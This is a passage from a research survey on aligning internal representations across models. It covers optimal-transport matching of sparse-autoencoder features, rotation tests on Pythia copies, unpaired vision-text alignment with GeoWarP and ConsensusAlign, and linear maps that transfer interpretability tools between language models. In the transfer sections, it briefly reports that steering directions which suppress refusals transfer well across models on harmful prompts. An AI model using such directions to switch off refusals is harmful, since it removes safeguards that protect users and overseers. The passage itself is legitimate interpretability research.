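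In *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, Cao, Do and Thai (2026) argue that comparing directions becomes unreliable even within one model when the layers are far apart. They represent each latent by the tokens that activate it most, weighted by activation strength. To compare latents from two layers, such as 5 and 20, they describe both sets of tokens by their hidden states in one of those layers, then compute the ordinary transport cost between the weighted sets. Latents active on different but similar tokens are therefore close together. Cao and colleagues prove that the nearest latent is the true match if it is closer than the second-nearest by more than twice the estimation error. They report that their method finds better matches than comparing directions or asking a language model. One could extend it to two models by running both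 on the same text, but the tokens would then be anchors.

*Soft matching* treats the neurons of two networks as equally weighted points, compares their responses to the same inputs, and solves an ordinary transport problem. Suvorikova and colleagues cite work by Longon and colleagues that applied it to SAE latents from networks with different seeds. A partial version can leave neurons unmatched if they have no counterpart.

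Suvorikova and colleagues' own method instead weights the latents by energy. The cost of a pair is $2(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the cosine between the two latents' activations on the same documents. In one comparison of two SAEs on a tiny language model, a latent in each was most active on "mom", "dad" and "my". The coupling sent 98.75% of the first latent's weight to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second latent's weight. The second latent accounts for almost all of the first and also covers something else, which a list of pairs would not show.

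The answer also depends on the text. The fraction of a latent's weight that went to a given partner differed significantly between stories about animals and stories about families in 91 of 120 tests, so a correspondence between two latents may hold for one kind of text but not another.

### Do features agree up to a rotation?

If two models had the same features in rotated positions, the distances between features within each model's dictionary would match exactly. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested this on nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model with 512 dimensions, each trained from a different random seed. In most layers, one copy's SAE reconstructed another copy's activations less accurately than always predicting the mean activation would. McCann then ran both copies on the same text, fitted a Procrustes map between their activations, and applied the SAE to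 the rotated activations, where it explained 85–99% of the variance.

This shows that a rotation aligns the activations well, but it is weaker evidence about individual latents, because an SAE can evidently reconstruct vectors that contain none of the model's features. In a smaller model that McCann trained on sequences of brackets, the SAE also explained 94–98% of the variance of random Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real activations.

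A stricter test is whether each latent is active on the same tokens in both copies. Before the rotation, at most 8% of the latents had activations that correlated above 0.5. Afterwards, 15% to 51% did, depending on the layer. Rotation therefore recovers many latents but leaves about half or more without a close counterpart, even though the models had the same architecture and training data.

McCann also claims that the fitted rotations are indistinguishable from uniformly random ones. This evidence needs care, because random starting weights favour no particular direction, so the rotation would be expected to look random, and a rotation fitted between two unrelated clouds might look random too. The claim is also hard to reconcile with McCann's finding that, without any rotation, the latents' directions had an average cosine of 0.91–0.93 with their best matches in the other copy's dictionary.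 After a random rotation in 512 dimensions, the best of about 4,000 unrelated directions would have a cosine of only about 0.16. The SAEs may have started from the same initial weights and stayed close to them, in which case the high cosines would reflect the SAEs' training and not the models. In a shorter account, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann asks for scrutiny of the random-rotation claim especially and notes that models with more than 10 billion parameters remain untested.

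The rotation suggests an indirect way to match latents without anchors. One could match the two models' activations on separate samples of text, fit a rotation to the matched activations, and use it to map one dictionary into the other model's space. Ordinary transport could then pair the latents by comparing their directions directly, instead of comparing the distances between latents. Because the rotation is fitted to many activations, it doesn't require every latent to have a partner. However, McCann fitted every rotation on shared text, so it is still unknown whether one could be found from separate samples.

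## How can a match be checked, and what do known pairs add?

A researcher who finds a rotation between two language models' representations using separate samples of text has no known pairs to check it against. The rotation may be correct, or it may be only nearly correct and fit about as well. The researcher can still rerun the solver, test the rotation on new points, or add more models.

### Rerunning the solver

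If wrong runs produce different couplings, two runs that agree are probably right. But agreement is evidence only if the runs could have disagreed. NGMA, the method of Syrota and colleagues, begins with a convex problem, so running it twice on the same points should give the same coupling whether or not that coupling is correct. A useful check therefore requires drawing new points or using a solver with random starts.

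Agreement between runs is also weaker evidence if wrong runs tend to produce the same wrong match. Seven of the 35 face alignments described earlier matched faces to their mirror images. If reruns on one pair of models failed this way at the same rate, two runs would agree 68% of the time, and both would be mirrored in about 6% of those cases.

One can also keep the run with the best objective value, but this helped little in tests by Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) in *From Pairwise to Collective*. They ran GeoWarP on every combination of seven vision encoders and three text encoders, with five random seeds, for a total of 105 alignments. The photographs and captions came from separate halves of MS COCO. GeoWarP failed 68 times, where failure meant a rank error above 0.05. Running four shorter searches and keeping the one with the best objective still failed 65 times.

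To find out why, Yin and colleagues compared the objective value of each failed map with that of a much more accurate map for the same two encoders. In 48 failures, the map was wrong but better than chance. The more accurate map had the better objective value in 44 of these, so the search had missed it and more restarts could have helped. In another 17 failures, the map was close to chance. The failed map had the better objective value in 15 of these, so a longer search would not have helped. Without known pairs, a researcher can't tell which kind of failure has occurred.

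GeoWarP's objective is the total similarity between mapped images and their assigned captions, not the Gromov-Wasserstein cost. But the Gromov-Wasserstein cost can also be lower for a wrong matching than for the correct one, as it was for some of the image classes discussed earlier.

### Testing the map on new points

Syrota and colleagues hold some points out of training and count how many of them have a *mutual nearest neighbour* after mapping. Suppose the map sends a point $x$ from A into B's space, and $y$ is the point in B's sample closest to where $x$ lands. The two are mutual nearest neighbours if no other mapped point is closer to $y$. The count falls if the map squeezes many points into one region or sends them where B has no data, but it can't show whether the points in a region are the right ones. Mapping each point to B and back has the same weakness, because a wrong map followed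 by its inverse returns every point exactly.

Syrota and colleagues also propose a *margin test*, which examines the data instead of a finished matching. For a point $x$, they plot the share of the data within distance $r$ of $x$ against $r$. If a symmetry exchanges two points, their curves must be the same, so different curves rule out any such symmetry. The test takes points at least a chosen distance apart and checks whether their curves differ by more than sampling error could explain.

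Sampling error is considerable. With 3,000 points, a standard inequality guarantees with 95% confidence that two measured curves both lie within 0.027 of the true ones. The test can therefore rule out a common curve only if the shares differ by more than about 5 percentage points at some radius. In the sphere experiments, the test never wrongly ruled out a common curve for the two symmetric distributions, but Syrota and colleagues acknowledge that it has limited power. When the test does rule out a common curve, the result applies only to the points compared, and some other pair could still share one.

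Two points can have the same curve without being interchangeable, as with the sorted lists of distances earlier. Syrota and colleagues constructed a distribution on the sphere that has no symmetry, although many of its points have the same curve. Their linear program, which matches points by these curves, still recovered the rotation to within 5 degrees.

### Why a mirrored match passes

Let $T$ be the true map from A to B, and let $S$ be a near-symmetry of the data, such as flipping a face from left to right. The map that applies $S$ first and then $T$ is wrong for almost every face, but it passes most of these checks:

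- It preserves distances almost as well as $T$ does, so its objective value is almost the same.
- The faces land where B has about as much data as before, so they find mutual nearest neighbours.
- It has an inverse, so the round trip returns each face to its start.
- A face and its mirror image have nearly the same distance curve, so the margin test would probably not separate them.

Reruns can expose the error only if some of them end at the true map, and even then the researcher can't tell which of the two candidates is right. The researcher can use catastrophic cost, the earlier measure of how well a stimulus set rules out large relabellings, to detect such a danger in advance, but not to choose between the candidates.

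### What a collection of encoders adds

Yin and colleagues found a better source of evidence. If a researcher has several vision encoders, all of them can process the same photographs, so the correspondence between their vectors is known exactly. The same is true of several text encoders. Only the correspondence between photographs and captions is missing. Their method, *ConsensusAlign*, uses the known part first:

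1. For each photograph, join the vectors from all the vision encoders into one long vector, and reduce these vectors to 768 dimensions with principal component analysis. Do the same for the captions.
2. Run GeoWarP once, between the two pooled spaces.
3. Fit a Procrustes map from each encoder into its own pool, using the known correspondence.
4. To get from any vision encoder to any text encoder, go into the vision pool, across to the text pool, and out again.

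| Method | Mean rank error | Failures out of 105 | Accuracy on ten image collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gromov-Wasserstein start, then refinement | 0.467 | 103 | 3.3% |
| GeoWarP | 0.146 | 68 | 10.9% |
| Best of four searches | 0.127 | 65 | 11.6% |
| ConsensusAlign | 0.010 | 0 | 19.6% |
| Rotation from 41,391 true pairs | 0.004 | 0 | 24.7% |

Pooling helps because it averages the encoders' tables of inner products, which partly cancels their individual peculiarities. Suppose seven vision encoders each have a CKA of 0.6 with some text encoder and 0.7 with one another, and their tables have equal norms. The CKA between their average and the text encoder is then $7\times0.6/\sqrt{7+42\times0.7}=0.70$. In the experiment, the CKA between the two pooled spaces was 0.73, compared with 0.48 to 0.68 for single encoders.

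However, making the spaces more similar isn't enough if the solver is poor. When Yin and colleagues replaced GeoWarP's cluster-based start with Gromov-Wasserstein on the pooled spaces, all 105 alignments failed. Adding encoders can also make alignment worse. Some larger collections failed because two versions of the vision model MAE agreed poorly with the other encoders, until the researchers gave such encoders less weight.

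The method also worked between languages. One run used five English and five Chinese sentence encoders, with no sentence in common between the two samples. It ranked the correct translation first for 89.5% of test sentences, compared with 92.9% for a rotation fitted on true pairs.

Maps between other encoders can also help check a candidate map between one vision encoder and one text encoder. Yin and colleagues did this with the 12 GeoWarP maps between pairs that included neither encoder. They averaged the 12 tables of scores for 5,000 photographs and 5,000 captions, found the best one-to-one assignment, and counted how often the candidate matched a photograph to the same caption. Among 161 candidates, in 97.4% of comparisons, a randomly chosen failed map agreed less with this assignment than a randomly chosen successful one. Ranking the two by their objective values was correct 87.3% of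 the time.

Agreement is low even for good maps, because no photograph's own caption is in the batch. On one combined set of captions, successful maps agreed with the others on 0.5–5.4% of photographs, compared with 0.02% by chance. The right cut-off therefore depends on the data. Yin and colleagues used true pairs from MS COCO to choose a cut-off. It separated good maps from bad ones between English and Chinese, but wrongly rejected 13 of 20 good maps on the combined set.

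The check did detect two cases where pooling failed. ConsensusAlign did no better than guessing at matching medical scans to their reports or molecules to their descriptions, and agreement between encoders stayed close to chance in both cases. A rotation fitted on true pairs had a rank error of 0.15 for the scans and 0.06 for the molecules, so a usable map existed, but wrong maps scored better on the objective. The check could still miss a failure if all the encoders inherit the same near-symmetry from the data, because their maps could all be wrong in the same way and still agree.

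### A few pairs as a check

A single known pair can distinguish a correct alignment from a mirrored one, and a few make the test reliable. In the face experiments, correct alignments ranked the true partner first for at least 94% of faces, and mirrored ones did so for at most 11%. A rule that accepts an alignment if it ranks the true partner first for at least three of five known faces would accept a mirrored alignment about 1% of the time and reject a correct one about 0.2% of the time.

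Checking a coarse alignment takes slightly more known pairs. If a map is no better than guessing, the rank error averaged over ten pairs has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.09, so an average of 0.15 would be very unlikely. Ten pairs can therefore show that a map is better than guessing, but not which points it has placed well.

### A few pairs for fitting

Fitting a map takes more pairs than checking one. Balestriero and LeCun prove that if two models differ exactly by a rotation in $k$ dimensions, $k$ pairs in general position determine it. In 768 dimensions, 20 pairs leave most of the rotation undetermined. Syrota and colleagues need fewer pairs because they assume that distances along the data surface are the same in both models. For a 10-dimensional surface, 11 pairs are enough if they lie close together and in general position. Real models match only roughly, so more pairs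 still help average out errors.

Unpaired data can supply much of the information that a few known pairs lack. Schnaus and colleagues extended GeoWarP to use known pairs in two steps. When it matches cluster centres, the known pairs act as extra points with fixed partners. When it fits the rotation, they receive about as much weight in total as all the provisional pairs. They compared this version with seven other methods on photographs and captions from MS COCO, with DINOv2 as the vision model and Qwen3-8B as the language model.

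| Known pairs | GeoWarP's rank error, compared with the best other method |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 | 14 to 28 times lower |
| 50 | 5.4 times lower |
| 100 | 3.2 times lower |
| 1,000 | Only slightly lower |

With no pairs, GeoWarP was as accurate as most of the other methods were with 100 to 500 pairs. With 20 pairs, it matched or beat five of the seven methods, even when they used 1,000 pairs. The first few pairs mostly improve details. When Schnaus and colleagues generated images from captions, the version without pairs got the broad class and scene right, and adding pairs made individual objects more accurate.

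This was a favourable combination of models. For a harder one, Yin and colleagues found that GeoWarP had a rank error of 0.023 with 1,000 pairs, while their pooled method had an error of 0.020 without any pairs. For the DINOv2 and Qwen3-8B combination, the pooled method without pairs was as good as a rotation fitted on 200 to 500 pairs. Combining pooling with pairs gave the lowest error for every number of pairs they tried.

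*SOTAlign* (Roschmann, Krzakala and colleagues, 2026), one of the seven competing methods, also combines paired and unpaired data. It first fits a linear map to a small number of pairs, then refines the alignment on unpaired images and texts with a loss, based on optimal transport, that transfers the relations between points from the rough alignment. The paper reports large improvements over earlier methods that use few pairs, but GeoWarP had a lower error than *SOTAlign* for every number of pairs in the comparison by Schnaus and colleagues. *SOTAlign* describes images and text as a testbed for other kinds of data, where large paired collections are scarce.

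### Two language models can read the same text

Matching language models without known pairs may be unnecessary, because both models can process the same text. Vectors are unpaired only when nobody knows which vector in one model corresponds to which in the other. Pairing them doesn't require labels that mark which prompts are harmful or which answers are true, so running a thousand unlabelled prompts through two models gives a thousand pairs.

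Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, used known pairs to fit linear maps between 11 language models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They fitted one map for each of the 110 ordered pairs of models and used it to transfer tools from the first model to the second. One tool was a *refusal direction*, which makes a model refuse requests when added to its activations. Another was a direction that scores how likely an answer is to be correct, tested on two sets of questions, ARC and TruthfulQA. The table shows the transferred tool's effect as a share of the effect of the second model's own tool. Negative values mean the transferred tool did worse than no tool.

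| Text used to fit the map | Refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% |
| The same, plus prompts like those the tool works on | 102% | 88% | 98% |
| Arithmetic problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% |

With only 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts, the imported refusal direction raised refusal to 102%. However, those prompts had to be labeled, and the second model's own refusal direction, computed from the same prompts, reached 97%. Importing the refusal direction therefore saves almost no work, although it suggests that the two models refuse by a similar mechanism. Importing is more useful for the correctness direction, which scored 88% on ARC, compared with −14% for the best direction found in the second model without labels.

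### Maps fail where they have no data

The prompts used to fit the map matter because a linear map can't learn about directions in which its training data never vary. Armstrong and colleagues measure this with a *coverage score*. Let $X$ contain the first model's activations on the training prompts, with each column centred, let $\lambda$ be the regularisation strength of the fit, and let $\delta$ be the tool's direction. The score is

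$$c=\frac{\|\delta\,(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top X\|}{\|\delta\|}.$$

The matrix multiplies each principal direction of the data by $s/(s+\lambda)$, where $s$ is the total squared variation along that direction. A direction with $s=9\lambda$ is multiplied by 0.9, and one with no variation is multiplied by 0.

If the two models are linearly related on these prompts, the expected angle $\theta$ between the imported tool and the target model's own tool satisfies $\sin\theta\le\kappa\sqrt{1-c^2}$, where $c$ is the tool's coverage score and $\kappa\ge1$ depends on the pair of models. Adding the harmful and harmless prompts raised the refusal direction's score from 0.88 to 0.995, which in the best case, $\kappa=1$, lowers the bound on the angle from 28 to 6 degrees. Across all the refusal experiments, tools that scored at least 0.95 reproduced 99% of the effect on average, while those that scored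 below 0.8 reproduced only 4%. Computing the score requires no labels from the target model.

Coverage may also explain an earlier, more pessimistic result. In *Thinking in Different Spaces*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) fitted linear maps for 20 combinations of language models. On new questions of the same kind, the maps explained on average about 50% of the variance for factual questions and 40% for arithmetic. But maps fitted on factual questions had an average $R^2$ of −3.83 on arithmetic, and maps fitted on arithmetic had an average of −1.73 on factual questions. A negative $R^2$ means that the map's predictions are worse than always predicting the mean. They concluded that models store different kinds of reasoning in perpendicular subspaces.

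The larger study repeated the experiment with nine subjects. Maps fitted on one subject averaged 0.48 on new questions from that subject and −1.94 on the others, but a single map fitted on all nine averaged 0.47. Evidently the models did correspond on every subject, and the single-subject maps failed on the others because they were fitted on too little data.

*Thinking in Different Spaces* also reports a result that may be a problem for Gromov-Wasserstein, which needs the distances between examples to be similar in both models. In one set of tests on factual questions, linear maps had an average $R^2$ of 0.34, while rotations, which preserve distances, had −0.56, worse than a map fitted on shuffled pairs. But matching doesn't require as close a fit as this test does. The rotation couldn't correct for a difference in mean or scale, which a researcher can remove before matching by distances.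 Even with that difference removed, a rotation has a negative $R^2$ whenever the average correlation between rotated and true vectors is below one half, because it can't shrink uncertain predictions. Dar's translated text vectors were close to that limit, and the method still found the right partners.

### Transferring whole dictionaries

*Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) tests SAE latents, which Armstrong and colleagues did not. *Stitching* means fitting a simple map from a layer of one model to a layer of another, so that the second model can continue the first one's computation. Chen, Merullo and colleagues fitted one linear map with an offset from a small model to a larger one, and another in the opposite direction. To apply the small model's SAE to the large model, they map the large model's activation into the small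 model's space, run the SAE, and map the result back. Together, these steps form a new SAE for the large model.

The transferred SAE gave mediocre reconstructions between two Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. It left 21–42% of the variance unexplained, partly because it can only represent a subspace with as many dimensions as the smaller model's activations. It was more useful as a starting point for training. In two small Pythia models, training that started from the transferred SAE took 30–50% less computation to reach about 90% explained variance, including the computation used to fit the maps.

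Other tools transferred unevenly. Directions that make a model answer in a given language worked well for some languages and hardly at all for others. Latents that respond to sentence structure transferred fairly consistently, but those that respond to meaning tended to transfer either very well or badly. All the pairs came from the same model family and shared a tokenizer, so they were easier to match than unrelated models.

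Stitching also requires choosing which layers correspond. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) trained a map that learns this correspondence. Their method, *MATCHA*, reconstructs each layer of one model from a weighted mixture of the other's layers, with weights that depend on the prompt. They fitted it on about 1,000 conversations for each of 42 ordered pairs of models and tested it on 300 other prompts.

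The reconstructed activation was closest to the right prompt's activation 81–85% of the time, depending on the models' relative sizes. When layers were instead paired at the same relative depth, the figure was 69–76%. Most layers were reconstructed from several neighbouring layers of the other model, and restricting each to a single counterpart made retrieval worse. A Gromov-Wasserstein matching between one layer of A and one of B would have the same restriction.

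How much this helped in practice depended on the tool. When Sudakov and colleagues transferred directions that suppress refusals, MATCHA did much better than the other methods on all three sets of harmful prompts. The gain was small for a probe that detects false answers. It scored between 0.66 and 0.69, compared with 0.65 to 0.66 for the relative-depth version, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

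### Training one dictionary for several models

One can also train a single dictionary for both models instead of matching two dictionaries afterwards. A *crosscoder* does this by learning one set of latents from several models' activations on the same text. *SharedSAE* extends the idea to four language models of about a billion parameters with different tokenizers. It cuts the text into pieces that end at the same place for every tokenizer, and gives each model its own maps into and out of the shared dictionary.

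During training, SharedSAE chooses which latents to activate based on all the models together half of the time, and on one randomly chosen model the other half, so that the dictionary can later be used with any single model. With one model at a time, the dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as a separate SAE for each model, compared with 69% for a crosscoder trained on the same data. The activations of SharedSAE's latents correlated 1.8 times as strongly between models as those of separate SAEs matched afterwards. New models could be added without changing the existing latents or their labels.

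These correlations are partly a result of the training, which rewards the models for using the same latents. They show that a shared dictionary can describe all four models, but not that each model would have produced the same dictionary on its own. Latents with the same label can also function differently in different models. Scores for how strongly each latent affects a model's output correlated at only 0.48 on average between models.

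### When pairs are missing or would assume the answer

The objection is right for two language models that a researcher can run. A few thousand shared prompts give better maps than anyone has found without pairs, and they let the researcher test those maps. The researcher can also use the same prompts to compare latents directly, without assuming which ones correspond, by checking whether they are active on the same words.

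Matching without pairs helps only when a model's internal vectors are available but the model can't be run, as with the leaked database and the lone SAE dictionary mentioned at the beginning. If a company offers a model only through an interface that returns text, a researcher has no internal vectors to match by any method.

Privacy doesn't always rule out known pairs. Two hospitals that can't exchange records could still create pairs by running their models on the same public data and exchanging only the resulting vectors. This fails if the models can't process the same inputs, for example because the hospitals measure different things.

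Pairs between different kinds of data may be physically impossible to get. If measuring a cell's gene activity destroys it, nobody can measure the same cell again with another technique. More often, getting pairs is possible but takes a lot of work. An expert could match ten scans to their reports by hand. Ten pairs are enough to reject a map that is no better than guessing, but far too few to fit one from pairs alone.

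The remaining case is research that tests the correspondence itself, such as the colour studies, which use the known labels only for scoring. Fitting a map on known pairs can't replace such a test, because a linear map can stretch one space to fit the other even when their distances disagree.
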